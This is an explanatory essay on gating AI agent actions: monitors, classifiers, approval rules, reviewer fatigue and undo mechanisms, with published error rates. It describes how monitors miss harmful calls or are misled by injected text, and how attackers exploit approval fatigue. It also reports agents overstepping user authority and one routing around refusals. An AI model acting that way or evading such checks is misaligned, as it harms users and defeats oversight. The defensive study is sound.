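A monitor needs at least the proposed call and the user's request. Earlier calls help it notice a repeated payment, and facts about the state help it tell a test database from a live one. It is harder to decide whether to include the results of earlier calls, because they can contain text written by outsiders.

Suppose a tenant tells an agent to "pay my rent" and the agent proposes a payment to an unfamiliar account. A monitor that can read the landlord's letter may find the account number there, but a fake letter can mislead the monitor as well as the agent. A monitor that can't read the letter can't be misled by it, but it also can't tell where the number came from. As a compromise, ordinary code can give the monitor a fact, such as "this account appears in no earlier payment", instead of the letter.

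The designer must also decide how much power the monitor's answer has:

```
refuse only:      run the call if the rules allow it AND the monitor allows it
refuse or permit: run the call if the rules allow it OR the monitor allows it
```

In the first design, the tenant's rules still allow payments only to the landlord and the power company, so a monitor's mistake may delay the rent but can't send it to a stranger. The second design also lets the agent pay a plumber who isn't on the list, but if the monitor makes a mistake, the agent could pay a thief.

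OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a version of the second design. It works in a sandbox with fixed limits, and a separate agent can review calls that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change. But the reviewer can let a particular call run outside those limits, so its mistakes matter as much as a person's would.

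### The classifier in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before it ran commands or changed files. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these approval decisions. Calls that only read or search run without a check, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier.

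In the version Anthropic first described, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a special prompt. It received the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Leaving out the results keeps injected text away from the classifier. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still recognize that the user didn't ask for the upload. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision.

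Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding explanations and results made it worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the longer record was harder to read. The classifier missed the fewest when it saw only the calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. This saves time on ordinary calls and removes most false alarms, at the cost of more misses:

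| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous call missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | dangerous call missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for accidents, but it comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

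When the classifier refuses a call, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

Error rates depend heavily on the task. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. The permission system let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were project edits that skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues designed these tasks to be difficult, so the figures don't contradict Anthropic's. But they suggest that the classifier is weakest where a user's request is vague, which is also where there is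 the least information for a fixed rule to use.

Later tests produced better results, although none repeated the one with 52 overeager actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands (89%), far more than human testers did. These commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about borderline cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings.

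Much of the new information is about state. The classifier now receives a list of what has changed in the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also receives information on whether code is going to a public or a private destination, since an upload that is routine when the destination is private can be a leak when it is public. Some categories, such as sending secrets outside the company, are now "hard denies", which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks.

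In another test, all 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed. But even without additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so this result is due much more to the agents' own resistance than to the classifier.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's own reviewer, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, performed on internal work. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's fixed limits. The reviewer judged the 720 that needed to go beyond them and approved 713. In synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code or steal data.

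### Ten harmful calls in 100,000

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds excellent, but most of the alarms will be false if harmful calls are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful. With Anthropic's published rates for real traffic and overeager actions, the expected counts are:

- caught: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3
- missed: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400

Only about one alarm in 49 is real. In general, if b is the share of calls that are harmful, c the share of harmful calls the monitor catches and f its false alarm rate, then

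share of alarms that are real = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one harmless call in 12,000. Other published rates give very different results:

| Error rates | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 8,499 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 |
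| Ji and colleagues, calls the classifier judged | 3.0 | 7.0 | 31,897 |

The last row is a pessimistic extreme, since it treats every call as if it came from a deliberately ambiguous task.

Whether 400 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the system handles them. If each one makes the agent try another approach, they add a few hundred retries. If each one interrupts a person, that person will see 48 harmless calls for every harmful one and may stop reading carefully. The monitor is useful in either case because it reduces the number of harmful calls executed from 10 to 1.7.

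The calculation assumes that calls are independent, but real mistakes come in clusters. A monitor that misreads "clean up the PR" as permission once will probably do so again, so an agent that makes the same request every night could cause the same harm each time. An attacker can also raise the base rate of harmful calls by making the agent propose many in a row.

### Judging a command by its effects

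Better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. The command "make clean" runs whatever cleaning steps a project's files define. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it may delete the source code. Even a very capable monitor can't distinguish the two cases if it reads only the request and the command, because the text is the same in both.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to approve it. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which network connections it attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

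They tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool:

| What the approving model received | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approving model | 71.6% | – |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
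| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the model could prevent harm only by treating nearly every call as suspicious. Predicting the effects didn't help it recognize the harmless twins, because it remained uncertain. The approving model must also be capable enough to use the observations. With a weaker one, they cut the share of harmless twins wrongly blocked from 53.9% to 4.9% but did not reduce harm.

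Wu and colleagues also replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, using the same agent and approving model for both. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on a broader set of 682 tasks. The comparison is good evidence that the effects matter, but the classifier ran on an OpenAI model and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, so these aren't error rates for auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

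Caper adds about half a second to each allowed command, on top of the roughly three seconds the model takes to decide. Both Caper and the temporary file layer that Adam and colleagues use for shell commands suit file changes but not bank payments.

### Judging whether an agent followed a policy

Customer service is a useful test because applying a company's policy requires facts from both its records and the conversation. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had GPT-5.4 turn each company's policy into a graph of required steps, and they checked the graphs by hand. After each customer message, a verifying model identifies the next step and passes it to the agent. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the system intercepts the call and reports what is missing.

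On the airline tasks, the researchers compared this with two other kinds of check. The agent was GPT-5.4, and the table shows its success rate over single attempts:

| Check | Agent must refuse a change | Agent must make a permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Code generated from the policy | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| Model reviews each proposed change | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% |

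All three checks stopped most forbidden changes, but the code also prevented much legitimate work. When simulated customers lied about their eligibility, they got a forbidden change in 20.0% of attempts without a check, 12.5% with the model that reviews each change and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

The largest improvement was on telecom tasks, where the agent guides a customer through long troubleshooting procedures. The share of these tasks it solved in all four attempts rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. The share rose from 46.0% to 62.0% on airline tasks and from 59.6% to 61.4% on retail tasks, where the increase could be due to chance. The telecom result mostly reflects how well the agent completes steps in order, so it is weaker evidence of how well it spots dangerous calls.

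Giving the agent the graph without a separate verifier did not improve its success on tasks that required a change. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the airline tasks, PolicyGuide did no better than the simpler review of each change. It also costs about $0.40 per conversation and only advises the agent. It intercepts at most one change between customer messages, and if the verifier has an error, it lets the change through.

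*Think Before You Act* uses code to check dates, sums and other facts in the records, and a small model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. The model gives a probability for each answer, and the gate treats an answer as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is at most 5%.

On the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 50% of attempts without a gate, 57% with the model's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Sending back every change once, whether or not anything was wrong, left success at 50%. This test used one attempt per task, so small differences mean little, but the code clearly accounted for much of the improvement. This result seems to conflict with the poor result for code in Kang and colleagues' test. Testing may explain part of the difference, because a round of repairs on logged calls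 cut this code's false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct calls.

The small model flagged few of the 260 labeled calls. It caught 32 of the 101 incorrect ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones. For 42 of the incorrect calls, no question covered the mistake, because the questions were based on the airline's policy and not on the customer's request. So adding a model doesn't help catch calls that go against what the user wants unless the questions it is given cover the user's request.

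The share of telecom tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight agents. It rose from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74.6% to 82.5% for Opus 5.5. Much of the gain probably came from a check that stops agents from giving up too early. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may not carry over to real customers.

### Model judgment or fixed rules

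The main argument for model judgment is that it can cover situations nobody foresaw. In one case at Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier detected the mismatch. A rule could have banned that role, but only if someone had thought to write it, and a general ban would also block the rare user who needs the role.

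Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that an agent's action is harmful when it uses more authority than the user granted, and that the text a model reads doesn't contain that grant. They conclude that training can't make a model reliably safe and that agents should have only the permissions they need, with fixed limits enforced from outside the model. The misses of Anthropic's classifier support part of this argument, since it usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. But sometimes the user's message is the only record of what the user allowed, and a fixed rule can't interpret "clean up old branches" any better than a model can. The argument is strongest for authority that someone can write down as a fixed rule, such as a budget or a list of recipients.

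Fixed rules also give the same answer every time and can't be persuaded. A cap of 1,500 applies no matter how convincing a letter is. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and their testers found cases in which someone could mislead it into approving a command. A repeatable rule can still be wrong, though, as the airline's faulty baggage gate showed.

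For payments, it therefore makes sense to enforce the fixed limits first and allow the monitor only to refuse payments that pass them. Suppose all ten harmful calls in the earlier example are payments from the tenant's account, and the monitor misses 1.7 of them on average. With a cap of 1,500 per payment, the average loss is at most 2,550. Without the cap, the first missed payment could take the whole 15,000.

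## Which calls should wait for a person or stay reversible?

In the earlier example, a good monitor still missed about one harmful call in six. A person can review some calls before they run, and developers can make others easy to undo. But reviewers are slow and lose concentration, and some calls can't be undone.

### A rule for asking

A system should hold a call for approval when

p × c × L > K

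where p is the chance that the call is harmful, c the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful call, L the loss this avoids, and K the cost of the review.

Suppose a review takes a minute and costs $1, and reviewers stop half of the harmful calls they see. A company's agent can issue refunds and delete database volumes. With rough guesses for the other numbers, the rule gives these answers:

| Call | State or history | Chance of harm | Loss avoided | Value of asking | Decision |
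|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund $50 | customer's first refund | 2% | $50 | $0.50 | run |
| refund $50 | customer's fifth refund this week | 20% | $50 | $5 | ask |
| delete volume | production, no usable backup | 1% | $500,000 | $2,500 | ask |
| delete volume | production, tested backup an hour old | 1% | $5,000 | $25 | ask |
| delete volume | scratch copy the agent made today | 1% | $20 | $0.10 | run |

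The last three calls use the same tool, and only the state of the volume changes the answer. Review thresholds for payments are a cruder version of this rule because they depend only on the amount.

The guesses matter little for the $500,000 database, because asking a person is worthwhile unless the chance of harm is below 1 in 250,000. The threshold for the refund is 4%, so the company should check how often its agent's refunds have been wrong.

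Reviewers also refuse some harmless calls. If they refuse a harmless call with probability f, and each such refusal costs D, the right side of the rule becomes K + (1 − p)fD. This makes asking about small refunds even less attractive, since a wrongly refused customer may complain.

### How people handle repeated requests

The value of c is the hardest to estimate and is often lower than one half. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because if 10 calls in 100,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.99% of all calls.

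In a controlled coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real developers. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to let a classifier approve calls by default. But even if real developers caught three times as many such commands, they would still miss more than half.

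Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking.

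People approve unwanted actions even when they have seen only a few requests, so fatigue isn't the only problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. About a third of them let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, and 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. The phone call was arguably helpful, so approving it is weaker evidence of inattention than approving the deletion.

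### When more questions make a system less safe

If reviewers get tired, each request also makes them worse at judging later ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then declines:

c(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests so far. With C at 25, the reviewer stops half of the harmful calls by the 50th request and only a fifth from the 65th onward.

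In simulations with 125 deliberately difficult actions, asking about everything let 57% of the dangerous ones through when C was 25, while asking about only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. The simulation assumes the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the exact optimum means little. It is still plausible that frequent questions make reviewers less reliable, which adds to the cost of asking. Suppose an unnecessary question about a refund lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, and the next request is to delete the $500,000 database. The expected loss from that deletion then rises by 0.02 × 0.01 × $500,000, or $100, which is far more than the $1 cost of the review.

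An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious call among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, a malicious call hidden among 50 harmless actions was approved 40% of the time. When it asked for approval of 26%, the attack failed until there were roughly 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue as a core vulnerability and cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause it.

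### Fewer and better-chosen requests

The obvious remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope. Fixed rules can allow or refuse many of the other calls, and a classifier can approve some of the rest. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent requests and automatic review that they could neither inspect nor control.

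Asking people less often doesn't by itself make them more careful. In a second version of Yan's experiment, a model handled the routine actions and passed only 10 of the 18 to participants, including all 7 unwanted ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than participants who reviewed all 18. But 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment can't show how much filtering helps over a long working day.

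A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed most decisions. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, and 133 of the 148 that went through had a participant's explicit approval. Systems that learn rules from past approvals can misread them, because someone who clicks "allow" fifty times may just be in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference.

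The agent can help decide when to ask a person. In an example from Bonagiri and colleagues, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but it isn't clear which Alice Smith the user means. It makes sense for the agent to ask, even though no rule forbids the call. Telling agents that they could stop and when to do so improved their safety scores more than twice as much as telling them only that they could.

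Batched review combines several decisions into one request. An agent could list twenty small refunds with the unusual ones at the top, or describe a whole plan before it starts. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users read plans more closely, but it doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because many who reject a plan probably just want a different solution.

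The timing of a batch also matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, placed checks during a long task wherever they would save the most time, counting both the time spent checking and the work lost to undetected errors. Compared with a single check at the end, this cut completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of 48 participants preferred it. Because the method minimizes time rather than harm, a payment in the middle of a batch still needs its own check beforehand if nobody can reverse it.

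The largest actions can justify a second reviewer. If each reviewer has a probability c of stopping a harmful call, two who decide independently, and can each refuse it, stop it with probability 1 − (1 − c)². When c is 50%, a second reviewer raises the chance of stopping the call from 50% to 75%. That second review is worth another $1,250 on average for the database, but only 25 cents for the first refund. At the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, two reviewers would stop only about 25% of harmful calls. They would stop fewer if both relied on the same misleading description or each assumed that the other had checked.

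*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval, rotating them between tasks, and planting known errors to test their attention. An operator can also use the planted errors to make its own estimate of c.

### What an approval should show

Reviewers can't stop a harmful call if the request doesn't show the harm. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code setup.py contains.

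Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much better information helps. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent, misled by injected text, copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about such requests, half of which were unsafe:

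| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the request stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It also quoted the user's restriction and let the reviewer open the records that supported this statement.

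Most of the improvement came from providing the facts. The further benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Stating the consequence also made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of steps. Real reviewers would probably do worse in all four conditions, because they rarely see dangerous requests and these volunteers knew to look for them.

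For the PocketOS deletion, a useful approval request would have translated the volume's ID into its effect:

```
Delete volume 3d2c42fb...
    target:    PocketOS production database
    your task: routine work in staging
    effect:    deletes the database immediately
    recovery:  no undo; last backup three months old
```

The gate should look up these facts itself, because the agent would probably have repeated its wrong guess about staging in its own description. If the gate can't find the date of the last backup, the request should list it as unknown.

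The recovery line matters because Salerno and colleagues found that people consider whether they can undo an action, not only what type of action it is. Sometimes the best response is to correct the call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a mode in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change the arguments before the call runs. A reviewer can fix the extra zero in a payment of 12,000 without making the agent start again.

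### What an approval should bind

An approval is useful only if it applies to the call that runs. A malicious web page could show the right recipient while the user decides, then replace it in a hidden field after the click. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a system that records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the outgoing request at the moment of sending, and asks the user again if either has changed.

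Sometimes a tool call's arguments stay the same but the situation changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid, which should lapse if the company then blocks the vendor. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the exact outcome, the current state, an expiry time and a single execution. It marks the approval as used before sending anything, so the same approval can't be used for a second payment after a crash or timeout.

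An approved command can also depend on files that change. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that in 296 of 542 commits (saved sets of code changes), the approved object stayed the same while files it relied on changed. A developer who approves "run deploy.sh" may therefore get a different deployment from the one they reviewed. The approval should include a fingerprint of the script and the files it uses.

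A simple version check would cancel an approval after every small change, so people would have to answer the same question again, which adds to their fatigue. It is better to cancel an approval only when a relevant fact changes, such as the vendor's status or the age of the backup, and to keep it when someone just adds a comment to the invoice.

Refusals need a defined scope too. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent stopped asking after several refusals and continued by another route. It wasn't clear whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. "Don't open my password file" still lets the agent look for the password elsewhere, while "don't do anything that needs my password" rules out the whole approach. An approval request could offer both options.

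### Making mistakes easier to undo

All these checks can fail, and reversibility reduces the loss when they do. Let u be the chance that someone notices a harmful call in time and successfully reverses it, and R the cost of doing so. The average loss from a harmful call is then

uR + (1 − u)L

Suppose the company can restore its $500,000 database for $2,000, and u is 90%. The average loss from a harmful deletion then falls to $51,800. If 1% of deletions are harmful, the expected loss per deletion is $5,000 without protection, $2,500 with a reviewer who catches half, and $518 with the undo option alone. Using both reduces it to $259, so adding the reviewer to the undo option still saves far more than the $1 a review costs.

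Delayed deletion is the simplest method. Railway now waits 48 hours before erasing a volume, and a recycle bin does the same for files. The system should cut off access immediately but keep the data, so that anyone who depends on it notices while recovery is still possible. The agent's credential must not allow the agent to empty the bin or shorten the delay.

Staged changes let a person inspect the result before it takes effect. Abdelwahab explains that users of Railway's dashboard can collect several changes, review the differences and discard any they don't want before deploying the rest. EffectMatch automates a similar step for database changes. It runs the command in a transaction that it keeps open, records every change and compares the changes with the approved outcome. It makes the changes permanent if they match and reverses them if they don't.

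Comparing a tool call's effects with an approved outcome can reveal changes that the command doesn't mention, such as a notification that the database adds automatically. In a test of EffectMatch on three database tasks, researchers planted extra, missing or altered changes. EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs, while a rule that checked only the command accepted them all. However, someone has to specify the approved outcome in advance, which is easy for an invoice but hard for a request like "tidy up the customer records".

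A dry run reports what a call would do without doing it. Before deleting old bookings, for example, the tool could report that the command matches 40,000 records, including 300 for next week. The report is accurate only for the state at that moment, so the deletion should apply to the reported records and not repeat the search.

Backups help when the original data is gone, provided that the credential that erased it can't erase them too. Railway's off-site copies met this condition. A company should also practise restoring its backups to learn whether they work and how much recent data it would lose.

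Some calls can't be undone, but another call, such as a refund after a mistaken charge, can partly make up for them. EffectMatch requires new approval for such a compensating action because it has effects of its own. This precaution is sensible because, as Abdelwahab notes, agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse. The compensation may also be incomplete, as when the agent cancelled the hotel but the non-refundable flight remained.

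### When an undo can't help

An undo window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 6 pm on Sunday. Customers will probably report a missing booking system by then, but it may be months before anyone looks for an archive of old tax records. The system should therefore notify the data's owner of each scheduled deletion, through a channel the agent can't change, and keep rarely used data for longer.

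A company can't recall leaked data, because a recipient can keep a copy. It can replace a leaked password, but it can't make its source code or a customer's medical history secret again. Anthropic's ten-point scale for harm reflects this by rating a leak of a company's entire source code 10 and the deletion of rows from a production database 7.

Settled transfers on a blockchain are also final unless the recipient chooses to send the money back, as the attacker in the Grok incident did with most of it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out more broadly that rollback may be impossible for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions. EffectMatch can't reverse opaque outside calls either, although it can stop the steps that depend on them.

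For such calls, the delay has to come before the action. A mail server could hold an agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a wallet could wait an hour before signing a large transfer. During the delay, the owner can cancel without consequence. A delay would be unsuitable for urgent payments, and it doesn't protect an owner who is asleep when the hour runs out. The wallet could instead require explicit approval for large transfers and cancel any that the owner doesn't respond to.
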